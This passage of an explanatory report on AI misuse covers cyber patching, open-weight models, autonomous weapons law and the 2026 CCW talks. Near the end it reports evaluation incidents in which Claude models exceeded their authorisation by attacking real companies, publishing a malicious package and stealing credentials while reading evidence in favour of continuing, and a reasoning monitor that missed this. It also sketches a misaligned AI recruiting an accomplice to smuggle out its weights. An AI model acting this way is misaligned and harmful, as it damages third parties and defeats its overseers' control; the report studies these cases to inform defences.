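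AI is also creating more repair work. In October 2026, developers disclosed so many serious flaws that the month became known as "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, expects the number of newly found flaws to take a long time to level off. Lambert saw reports of strain on emergency response teams as a sign that the system was working. Large technology companies can probably keep up, but a small hospital with one computer technician is in a much worse position, because a gang can use any published flaw the hospital has not repaired to attack it.

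### Policing and deterrence

Police and intelligence services can act directly against attackers by arresting a gang before it strikes, and the prospect of arrest may persuade others not to try. Unlike patching, which lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds, deterrence lowers the number of attempts. If the threat of prison put off half of the 1,000 attackers in the example, each with a 3% chance of success, expected successes would fall from 30 to 15.

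The threat of arrest may deter a ransom gang, unless the gang operates from a country that will not arrest its members. It does little to deter someone who plans to die in the attack. States rarely fear arrest, but they may fear sanctions or retaliation if the victim can prove who was responsible. Chan warns that a non-state group could make an attack on one country appear to come from another, in which case retaliation would punish the wrong people.

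Chan also proposes that governments share information about people who have tried to misuse models, including examples of their prompts and patterns of behaviour. Someone whose account is closed can try another developer, but will find it harder to start again if the first developer has warned the police and other developers.

Preparations for an attack may leave few traces. O'Hanlon points out that work in laboratories and on computers does not need the large, distinctive sites that make nuclear programmes easier to detect. Police could compensate by watching more people more closely, but this could make misuse by the state easier. Martin warns that surveillance introduced against terrorists could expand to other purposes and strengthen an authoritarian government.

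### When anyone can download the model

Open-weight models weaken refusals, identity checks and staged release, because each of these depends on the developer keeping control of the model. Anyone who downloads a copy can remove the refusals and filters and use the model without an account. The developer cannot withdraw the model if testers later find a dangerous ability. DNA screening, patching and policing still work, since they don't depend on which model the attacker used.

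How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long ago closed models first reached open-weight models' current scores. On 3 December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. The gap is wider in hacking, where Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in that field, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

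If the gap in hacking ability between open-weight and closed models stays the same, an open-weight model will match GPT-6.2 Astra around May or June 2027. Anyone could then have a hacking ability like the one AISI tested, without needing to get around safeguards. On this estimate, safeguards on closed models give defenders about half a year.

Supporters of open release reply that a model should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what people can already find or download. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a Swiss family of open models, applies this test to weapons someone might try to make at home. The developers removed the model's refusals and asked it for instructions. Its recipes looked realistic, but none contained enough information to succeed, and all of the information was already on the web. The developers did not test biological or nuclear weapons, which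 they considered beyond the reach of someone working at home.

Marginal risk is a fair test of a single release, but it can miss risk that builds up over many releases. Suppose each new open-weight model raises an attacker's chance of success by 5% compared with the model before it. Each increase is small, but after ten releases the chance is 63% higher than at the start. A government would need to compare each new model with a fixed starting point as well as with its predecessor.

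Open models also help defenders. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patient data to an outside company, and researchers can study its weaknesses without the developer's permission. A ban in one country would deprive its own defenders of these benefits, while attackers could still download models released elsewhere. These are good reasons not to treat every open-weight model alike, but they are weaker reasons to release a model that could take over a well-defended network for $168. Attackers could use such a model at once, and many defenders would need months to prepare.

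### Withholding a discovery

Developers sometimes restrict knowledge instead of a model. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so no software update can repair the affected methods. They do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rely on different mathematics.

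The companies told the US government about the discoveries and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries. They also began strengthening the safeguards on their models, including the models they use internally, to prevent the models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Both companies now plan to move their systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

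Withholding the details hampers defenders less here than it would with most software flaws, because a bank can adopt the new standards without knowing what is wrong with the old ones. A repair to a browser, by contrast, can reveal the flaw it fixes, as Lee's experiment showed. The main disadvantage of withholding the details is that outside cryptographers can't check how serious the weaknesses are, so organisations must rely on two companies and a government when deciding how urgently to act.

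The findings may not stay secret, because two companies found weaknesses independently and a third could do the same. The statement acknowledges that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research, and cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Withholding the findings therefore gains time for the move to new standards, much as safeguards on closed models gain time before open-weight models catch up. The new standards will not protect messages that a spy agency has already intercepted and stored, which the agency could still read if the old encryption turns out to be breakable.

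## What are autonomous weapons, and how are they addressed?

Most measures against misuse are designed for cases where the person using an AI system is breaking the law or the developer's rules, but a soldier who launches an autonomous weapon may be doing neither. Governments therefore argue mainly about which of these weapons an army may use, and under what conditions. They also disagree about which weapons count as autonomous.

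### Three definitions

The US Department of Defense sets its policy on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This definition includes weapons that an operator supervises and can stop. The directive doesn't ban any of these weapons outright, but it requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces receive them.

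The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the law of armed conflict, puts more emphasis on what the user does not know. Its 2021 position describes an autonomous weapon as one that strikes when its sensors match something to a general "target profile", such as the shape and heat of a tank. The person who switched it on does not choose the particular target or know exactly when and where it will strike.

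The parties to the CCW wrote their definition through a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS. The group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025), described these systems as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. The group adopted a revised version on 4 September 2026. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained that day that the test is what a weapon "is capable of" doing, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations. The group considered wording based on a weapon's purpose or main function but did not adopt it. A government therefore cannot exempt a weapon by saying that it was built for something else.

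In den Bosch also distinguished a specific group of targets from a class of targets. If officers identify a particular enemy formation and send a missile at it, they have chosen the target group. If they tell a drone to attack armoured vehicles and the drone selects which ones, the weapon falls within the definition. The American directive makes a similar distinction, but its category of "semi-autonomous" weapons depends on what a weapon is intended to do, whereas the definition in the CCW text depends on what it can do.

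The word "lethal" caused a long dispute. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* lists New Zealand, Brazil, Norway and the Philippines among the many states that wanted to drop it in 2025. They argued that death is an effect of using a weapon, not a feature of it, and that autonomous weapons can also injure people and destroy property. The chair kept the word but proposed defining it as the capacity to kill.

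Four kinds of equipment show where the definitions part.

| Equipment | US directive | ICRC | CCW text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | No, the directive excludes mines | Yes, a rudimentary one | Doubtful |
| Missile-defence gun in automatic mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loitering munition that finds its own targets | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Software that recommends targets | No | No | No |

A landmine explodes when something heavy enough presses on it, so nobody chooses the victim. The CCW entry is doubtful because it is debatable whether a pressure fuse "identifies" anything. The question matters little in practice, because other treaties already deal with mines.

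A missile-defence gun, such as the American Phalanx on warships, tracks incoming missiles by radar and fires faster than a sailor could. A sailor switches on the automatic mode and can switch it off. The gun meets all three definitions, but hardly anyone wants to ban it, because it fires at missiles over open sea. The American directive exempts most such defensive weapons from the senior review if they do not select people as targets.

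A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area, then dives onto a target and explodes. Israel's Harpy searches for enemy radars and attacks them by itself, so it is autonomous. Many other models send video to an operator, who picks the target. Those models do not meet the definitions unless they can also find and attack targets without an operator.

A decision-support system only recommends targets, so it falls outside all three definitions. The person who decides may have only seconds to approve each recommendation. Press reports have linked this danger to the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran. A treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover such software.

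### How the law of armed conflict applies

International humanitarian law places its duties on the people who plan, order and carry out an attack, not on the weapons they use. For example, an officer can break the law by launching a drone in the wrong place.

The principle of distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objects. Whether they can comply when using an autonomous weapon depends as much on the weapon's surroundings as on its software. Suppose a drone recognises 95% of the tanks it sees and mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for tanks, and an army has enough drones to attack everything they identify as a tank.

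| Area | Tanks | Civilian vehicles | Expected strikes on tanks | Expected strikes on civilian vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned front line | 20 | 10 | 19 | 0.1 |
| Busy town | 20 | 2,000 | 19 | 20 |

With the same software, almost every strike at the front hits a tank, but more than half of the strikes in the town hit civilians. Engineers would have to cut the error rate from 1% to 0.005% to make the town as safe as the front. The commander could get the same result by keeping the drones out of the town.

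Distinguishing lawful targets from unlawful ones is even harder when the targets are people. A tank can be recognised by its shape, but a soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight becomes unlawful to attack while wearing the same uniform, and a farmer carrying a rifle may be a civilian. Attackers have to judge behaviour in such cases, and a camera system trained to recognise shapes is poorly suited to that.

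Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. There is no formula for this, but destroying a tank that is about to fire on a village may justify a risk to a nearby house, while destroying a broken-down tank may not. A commander who launches an autonomous drone must make this judgement in advance, yet the drone might take forty minutes to find a tank, and by then a bus full of people may have stopped beside it.

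The principle of precaution requires attackers to do what is feasible to check their targets, to choose weapons and methods that spare civilians, and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. An operator with a working video link can call off a drone strike, unless the enemy is jamming the radio. Jamming is a main reason for giving drones autonomy, and when it blocks the link, attackers must have taken their precautions before launch, for example by limiting how far the drone may fly and setting it to shut down after ten minutes.

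States broadly agree that people must stay in control, but they mean different things by it. The ICRC wants "meaningful human control". In den Bosch told delegates that the agreed text requires control and human judgement, and that the people using a weapon must be able to understand its likely effects. Turkey accepted the text on the understanding that it creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the September preparatory meeting, Russia also calls human control important but wants each state to decide what form it takes.

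### Ban some, regulate the rest

Most supporters of a treaty favour a two-tier approach, in which states would ban the autonomous weapons they consider unacceptable and restrict the others.

The ICRC's version, set out for the final GGE session (ICRC, 2026), would prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. Its earlier recommendations would also prohibit weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict. The remaining weapons could attack only objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and radars. They could not attack bridges, lorries or schools, even when military use makes these lawful targets, because a sensor that detects a bridge may not detect how it is being used.

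The second tier would also limit where, when and for how long a weapon may operate. This idea already has some support in the CCW. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* lists limits on the types of targets and on the duration and scope of operations among that year's agreed conclusions. In the example of the drone and the town, such limits would prevent most of the mistaken strikes.

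Of the equipment in the table, the ICRC's proposal would allow the missile-defence gun and the radar-hunting drone, with restrictions, and ban a drone that searches a trench for soldiers.

States disagree most about which weapons to ban. One proposal would ban only weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. Using such weapons is already unlawful, so this ban would mostly restate existing duties. A ban on all autonomous weapons that target people would be new law, because it would cover even a weapon that could reliably tell soldiers from civilians. Diplomats can support "two tiers" without saying which ban they mean, and this ambiguity contributed to the arguments in November 2026 about "codifying" the law.

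### What is known about use in war

Autonomous defensive weapons have been in service for decades. Navies openly operate guns like Phalanx. Friendly fire incidents involving the Patriot system show that autonomous air defences can kill people on their own side.

Evidence about weapons that search for people or vehicles is weaker. In 2021, UN experts reported that forces in Libya had used the Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone the year before, and described it as programmed to attack without a data link to its operator. They did not establish that a drone had picked a victim by itself or that anyone had died in such an attack, though many newspapers called the drone's use the first autonomous killing. The manufacturer said that an operator has to order each strike.

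Target-locking drones in Ukraine can finish an attack after jamming cuts the radio link, but they are not autonomous if a pilot chose the target. According to *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP in The Express Tribune, countries already use weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention. That is true of air defence, but it does not show how often drones at the front choose their own targets.

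Casualty figures seldom separate autonomous drones from piloted ones, so they can't be read as counts of deaths from autonomous weapons. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) describes autonomous weapons, "particularly drones", as increasingly common in Ukraine, Sudan and elsewhere. It quotes Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, saying that drones caused most of the year's casualties in Ukraine, and cites UN reports that drone attacks in Sudan killed at least 19 people in one weekend, ten of them children. Pilots fly many of these drones by remote control. The figures still show how deadly drones have become, and how much harm could follow if armies let software choose targets.

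### The case for new rules

Supporters of a treaty worry that nobody would be held responsible for a mistake. If a drone destroyed a school bus, the commander might have believed it would attack only tanks, the soldier who launched it might have been following orders, and the engineers might have written the software years earlier. A court usually cannot convict someone of a war crime without proof that they intended the harm or knowingly risked it. The state could still owe compensation, but the victims may have no way to make it pay.

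The same difficulty arises when a conventional missile goes astray, but it grows as the weapon makes more decisions between launch and strike. Clear limits on where and for how long the weapon may operate would reduce the difficulty, since a court could find that a commander who broke them had done wrong.

Autonomous weapons can also repeat an error many times. If one pilot mistakes a tractor for an armoured vehicle, the next may still see it correctly, but a thousand drones running the same software will all tend to make the same mistake until somebody corrects it. Unlike with pilots, the correction reaches every drone at once, so the harm depends on how many strikes happen before anyone notices the error.

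The speed of autonomous weapons creates a risk of accidental war, as well as a danger to civilians. Suppose two rival states each place autonomous weapons along their border, programmed to answer an attack within seconds. One system mistakes a flock of birds for incoming drones and fires, and the other fires back. The two states might be at war before any official has checked what happened. Requiring a person to approve the use of force would slow the response, which could give officials time to catch the mistake.

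The argument from dignity is that a person should not die because a sensor matched them to a profile, even if the match was correct and the weapon worked as intended. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called machines that take lives without human control "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant", according to the American radio station WZDM. Critics reply that an artillery shell cannot consider its victims either. The reply has some force, but someone at least decided to fire the shell at those people or that place. If the dignity argument succeeds, it supports a ban on autonomous weapons that target people but would still allow those that attack tanks or missiles.

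UN human rights chief Volker Türk says autonomous weapons could soon become widely accessible, according to Deen. A treaty between states would not bind a terrorist group, but if fewer factories made the weapons, the group would have fewer to steal or buy.

### The case against them

Opponents of new rules argue that autonomy can make war less harmful to civilians. Russia told the September meeting that autonomous weapons have major advantages in this respect. A machine does not panic or take revenge, and an army can risk letting a drone wait for a clearer view, whereas a soldier under fire may shoot first. There is little public evidence to test the claim. A fair test would compare mistaken strikes by autonomous drones with those by pilots in the same conditions, but armies do not publish such figures.

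The answer also depends on what an army would do without autonomous weapons. If jamming prevents it from flying piloted drones, it might shell the whole area, which could kill more civilians than an autonomous drone would, or it might not attack at all.

Autonomous weapons can protect the soldiers who use them. A crew that would have had to drive within range of enemy guns can stay kilometres away, and one operator can launch many drones. For a smaller army facing a larger one, this may be the strongest argument for using them. But governments may start wars more readily if they expect few of their own soldiers to die.

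Opponents of new rules hold that existing law is sufficient. Russia sees no convincing argument for further restrictions, and Turkey opposes using the GGE's work as a step towards a binding treaty. Humanitarian law does already cover autonomous weapons and prohibit indiscriminate attacks, but it does not specify how long a drone may search for targets or what error rate is tolerable in a town. Two careful armies could apply it to the same drone and reach opposite conclusions. Austria warned in September that many different national interpretations could undermine the law, and existing law alone seems unlikely to prevent that.

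### From expert talks to a draft

After three informal meetings, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 they instructed it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". That meant the experts were to write the contents of an agreement without deciding whether it would be a treaty.

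The group met formally for 30 days over the next three years and worked from the chair's draft. Support for treaty negotiations grew. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 such countries by August 2026, including 66 parties to the CCW.

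The text the group adopted on 4 September was weaker than many of these states wanted. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Austria still judged the text good enough to start negotiations, as did Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Turkey joined the consensus only after recording several reservations, including that the word "must" in the text refers to each state's existing obligations.

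### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties then met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November for the CCW's Seventh Review Conference. They decide by consensus, so any one of the 128 can block a proposal. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that Russia used this power to block the opening session in a dispute over the European Union's speaking rights, and that delegates had to work informally all week.

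A clear majority wanted to negotiate a legally binding protocol to the convention by 2028. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for a binding treaty, which they wanted to finish within a year, according to a Guardian report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). Jurist, a legal news service, reports that Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

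The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law was enough and that any talks had to balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests. China's position was less definite. In September it had supported developing rules within the CCW and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept, but did not call for a treaty. Britain had likewise praised the CCW as the right forum and avoided the word "negotiate".

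Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal shrank over the last two days.

| Time | What the draft asked states to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with all the main parts in square brackets, which mark words not yet agreed |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
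| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Thursday's bracketed text already contained most of the changes that later weakened the text. One alternative replaced "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", almost the same words as the GGE's old mandate. Another replaced "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". Delegates had also drafted a sentence under which the agreement would mainly clarify or codify existing law and add new rules only "where necessary".

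On Friday nobody seemed to know what a "framework protocol" was, since the CCW is already a framework to which states attach protocols on particular weapons. The majority then gave up the protocol step by step to win over Russia and the United States. By 2:00 on Saturday, it had agreed that the result need not be binding, which was its most important concession. Russia still objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were dropped. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow allowing any negotiations.

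The lost verb may matter less than the other deletions. In 2019 the UN General Assembly approved a proposal, sponsored by Russia itself, for a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime. The committee produced a treaty five years later, but its mandate had specified a convention from the start. The CCW mandate specifies neither a treaty nor prohibitions, so supporters will have to win agreement on both again.

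The GGE now has two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft the text and recommend whether it should be binding. The majority wanted a finished protocol by 2028, but the parties may now end that year with a draft and still have to agree by consensus on its legal status. Ratification would then take more time.

Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, called it "an empty agreement". The Swiss description is defensible in a narrow sense, because the old mandate covered only the elements of an instrument and the new one covers the instrument itself. But that is a small advance after 13 years of talks, and either Russia or the United States can block the next advance.

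### Routes outside the convention

The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so no single state can block it. Its first resolution on autonomous weapons passed in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and its second passed a year later by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. The United States voted for both. In November 2025, the Assembly's disarmament committee backed a third by 156 votes to 5, and the United States joined Russia in voting against it. In October 2026, 163 states supported the most recent resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

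These resolutions are not legally binding, and voting for one does not commit a state to joining a treaty. While 163 states backed the resolution, only 98 were counted as open to a binding instrument.

The Assembly could go further and open treaty negotiations itself, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. It also adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by vote in 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the same text at the negotiating conference. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons could similarly take the GGE's draft to the Assembly.

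A group of willing states could also negotiate outside the CCW. Norway began the "Oslo Process" after the CCW failed to agree on cluster munitions, and the process led to a ban in 2008. Canada had sponsored a similar process against anti-personnel mines a decade earlier. Rauf expects states to decide on such a process for autonomous weapons after seeing what the CCW achieves in 2027 and 2028. Løvold thinks serious states will have to negotiate elsewhere now. Russia, which can block progress in the CCW, calls discussion in any other forum counterproductive.

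Negotiating a treaty outside the CCW would probably produce stronger rules but bind fewer of the major military powers. The United States, Russia and China never joined the bans on mines and cluster munitions. Such treaties can still discourage manufacturers and investors, and can make a weapon embarrassing to use, but they are fragile. In 2025, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, moved to leave the mine ban because they feared an attack. States that gave up a simple weapon like mines when they felt less threatened might hesitate to give up autonomous weapons that they expect an enemy to use.

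### Why AI developers can do little

Refusals, filters and identity checks work when a user needs a developer's general-purpose model, but a drone can recognise tanks without one. An engineer can train a small image-recognition program on pictures of vehicles and run it on a cheap computer inside the drone. Such a program can have just a few million adjustable values, while frontier models are many thousands of times larger. It doesn't take requests that it could refuse, and it works without an internet connection or an account that anyone could close.

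Much of the necessary software is also in common civilian use. Programs that find objects in video are freely available and are used in factories, farms and cars. A developer could not withhold them from armies without withholding them from everyone else. Rules that apply only to very large AI models would not cover them.

Even when a weapon uses a frontier model, the customer is usually a lawful military. The developer can write limits into the contract or decline to sell, but the military may turn to a competitor, use an open-weight model or build its own. The developer's safeguards are more clearly useful against a terrorist who asks a chatbot to help program an armed drone, which is also a case of misuse.

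Arms manufacturers and the officials who buy from them have more influence over the finished weapon. A SIPRI briefing at the March 2026 talks described procurement as the stage at which armies specify how people will interact with a weapon and carry out legal reviews. Buyers can insist on a timer, a geographic boundary and a working way to abort, all of which are harder to add after delivery.

### Why compliance is hard to verify

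Inspectors can count missiles or measure uranium enrichment, but an autonomous drone may look exactly like a piloted one because the difference is in its software. An army could show inspectors a drone that waits for an operator's command, then install a program the next morning that lets it act without one.

The CCW's test is based on what a weapon can do, so governments can't excuse a weapon by citing its purpose. The test also makes inspection harder, because an inspector would need to know all of the weapon's capabilities. Almost any armed drone with a camera and a computer might become autonomous after a software update, so the inspector would have to read the software. Armies fear that this would reveal weaknesses to an enemy. Turkey stated in September that nothing in the GGE report should be read as requiring states to share source code or training data.

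Evidence from the battlefield is no easier to obtain. A wrecked drone might contain a chip that could run a targeting program, but investigators would still need to find out whether the program was running and who chose the target. The attacking army holds those records, and the disputed reports from Libya show how little outsiders can establish without them.

Some limits would be easier to check than others. If a treaty banned autonomous attacks on people, investigators would at least have reason for suspicion when weapons repeatedly struck individuals in an area where jamming had made remote control impossible. They would have much less to look for under a ban on weapons without "sufficient" human judgement.

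States sometimes accept arms rules that nobody can fully verify. The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers has no inspection system, and armies have not fielded such lasers on any scale. But few armies thought they needed blinding lasers to win. Many think they need autonomous drones, so they would have more reason to break rules limiting them and to suspect their rivals of doing the same.

Armies could make compliance easier to check by keeping tamper-resistant records of each strike, including who approved the target, when, and what information that person had. They could show the records to investigators after a suspected violation without publishing the software. The records might prove that an officer pressed a button four seconds after the software proposed a target, but people could still dispute whether the officer exercised any judgement in that time.

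## Which cases fall into more than one category?

Some cases are hard to assign to a single category. If a log showed that an officer approved a strike after four seconds, for example, it would still be unclear whether to blame the officer, the software or the army that allowed so little time. For each case, it helps to ask who intended what, what failed, and which measure would have prevented the harm. If two categories lead to the same measure, choosing between them makes little practical difference.

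### Tests that attacked real companies

In four incidents in 2026, Anthropic's Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations while taking hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Anthropic found three of them by reviewing 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic disclosed the fourth in September.

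An outside company, Irregular, had built all the tests. In each, the model had to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told Claude in the prompts that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompts did not limit where Claude could search.

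| Model | What it did | Its reaction to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared a name with its fictional target, in four separate runs | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that real systems installed | Concluded that it was still in a simulation |
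| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |

Mythos 5 went the furthest. On the fictional network, it found instructions telling new staff to install a package that did not exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software comes, although it had written early in the run that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It needed an email address to register and first tried to get one by obtaining money for a phone number, but eventually found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials stolen from that system to enter the company's database.

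The incidents are closer to loss of control than to misuse. They resemble misuse because Anthropic had told the models to attack something, but the intended targets were fictional and nobody wanted to harm a real company. The damage was small enough that the incidents count only as a deviation on Stix and colleagues' scale.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models seemed to believe that everything was simulated. It revised this view in September, saying it had relied too heavily on what the models had written about their beliefs. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the run and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies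 of the model, shown the same computer outputs without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise a real system.

Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and had pursued their task recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the assigned task. This is a company's assessment of its own products, although METR has agreed to investigate the same incidents and Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript. A test by Britain's AISI supports the revised diagnosis, because a misconfiguration cannot explain the result. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), AISI had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, and the model still took unauthorised actions.

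Anthropic believes that isolating the tests from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. Clearer instructions would probably have helped too, since Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when researchers added clues that it had no authorisation. Better training has reduced the problem but not eliminated it. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

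Hacking filters, one of the measures that would have worked, were designed for human misuse, but they can block hacking whether a person or a model initiates it. Anthropic found that the filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. It had switched such filters off for the tests to measure what the models could do. By contrast, a monitor that looked for sabotage and recklessness in the models' written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the targets as simulated.

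### Accomplices and deliberate releases

Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned AI system that recruits a criminal to help smuggle out its weights. The criminal might want a powerful model without safeguards, and the developer would be unable to control the copy. The researchers add that cases combining misuse and misalignment may need additional measures beyond those used for each risk separately.

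A developer can stop the plan by stopping either partner, because it needs both. Suppose monitoring catches 80% of the system's attempts to contact an accomplice, and security around the weights stops 80% of attempted thefts. Either measure alone lets 20% of attempts through. If they work independently, the two together let through 4%.

The system and its accomplice could undermine the independence of the two defences. If the accomplice worked for the developer, he might switch off the monitor, or the system might tell him which files the security team watches. A developer therefore has good reason not to put one employee in charge of both defences. The threat of prison works only on the accomplice, who might turn the system down or report it.

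A person might also release an uncontrolled agent on purpose, for example by starting it on rented servers, telling it to steal money and copy itself, and then throwing away the passwords. Shah and colleagues count only unintended loss of control as misalignment, so this would be misuse. Until the release, a refusal by the model, an identity check or fear of prison could stop the person.

Arresting the person who released the agent would not stop it. Cloud companies would have to find its copies and shut them down, just as they would if it had escaped by itself. If the person had released it as an experiment and meant no harm, a court might pass a lighter sentence, but the cloud companies would have the same work to do.

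### Armed drones outside armies

Islamic State fighters dropped grenades from shop-bought drones during the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017. Those drones were not autonomous weapons, because pilots steered them by radio. If a similar group added software that recognises vehicles or people and let it choose the targets, its drones would be autonomous weapons, and using them would also be misuse. Grey and Segerie class all autonomous weapons as misuse, and they expect most real AI risks to combine several causes.

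Most of the response would be the same as for any other armed group, including arrests, controls on explosives and guards at likely targets. But autonomy would change part of the defence. Guards can jam a piloted drone's radio link or trace the signal to find the pilot. A drone that picks its own target needs no link, so guards would have to shoot it down, catch it in a net or keep people out of its sight. Police would be right to treat the case as misuse and pursue the people responsible, but a city that prepared only for piloted drones might buy jammers that don't work against autonomous ones.

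### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, fought over whether a company may limit how a lawful army uses its model. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The department's terms of use allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

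Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance was meant to prevent misuse by a government, while its limit on autonomous weapons was mainly meant to prevent mistakes by the model. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, objected to mass surveillance even where it is legal. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Amodei did not oppose autonomous weapons in principle and wrote that they might prove critical to national defence, but he considered today's frontier models too unreliable to power them. He said the department had not accepted an offer of joint research to improve their reliability.

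The department held that the government, not a supplier, decides how the armed forces use lawful tools. According to Common Dreams, its spokesman, Parnell, called access for "all lawful purposes" a common-sense request and said Anthropic's refusal could put military operations and troops at risk. On 24 February, Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable but that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise he would declare it a "supply chain risk", which would exclude it from defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic denied wanting a veto and repeated in a later statement that operational decisions belong to the military and that its only concerns were the two exceptions.

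Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning, the official who had written the department's case against Anthropic emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and said they were "very close".

Two courts applying different laws have since reached opposite conclusions. On 27 August, the California court ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. It found that the limits on military use existed only in the contract, and that Anthropic could not view, alter or shut down a model once the department was running it. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

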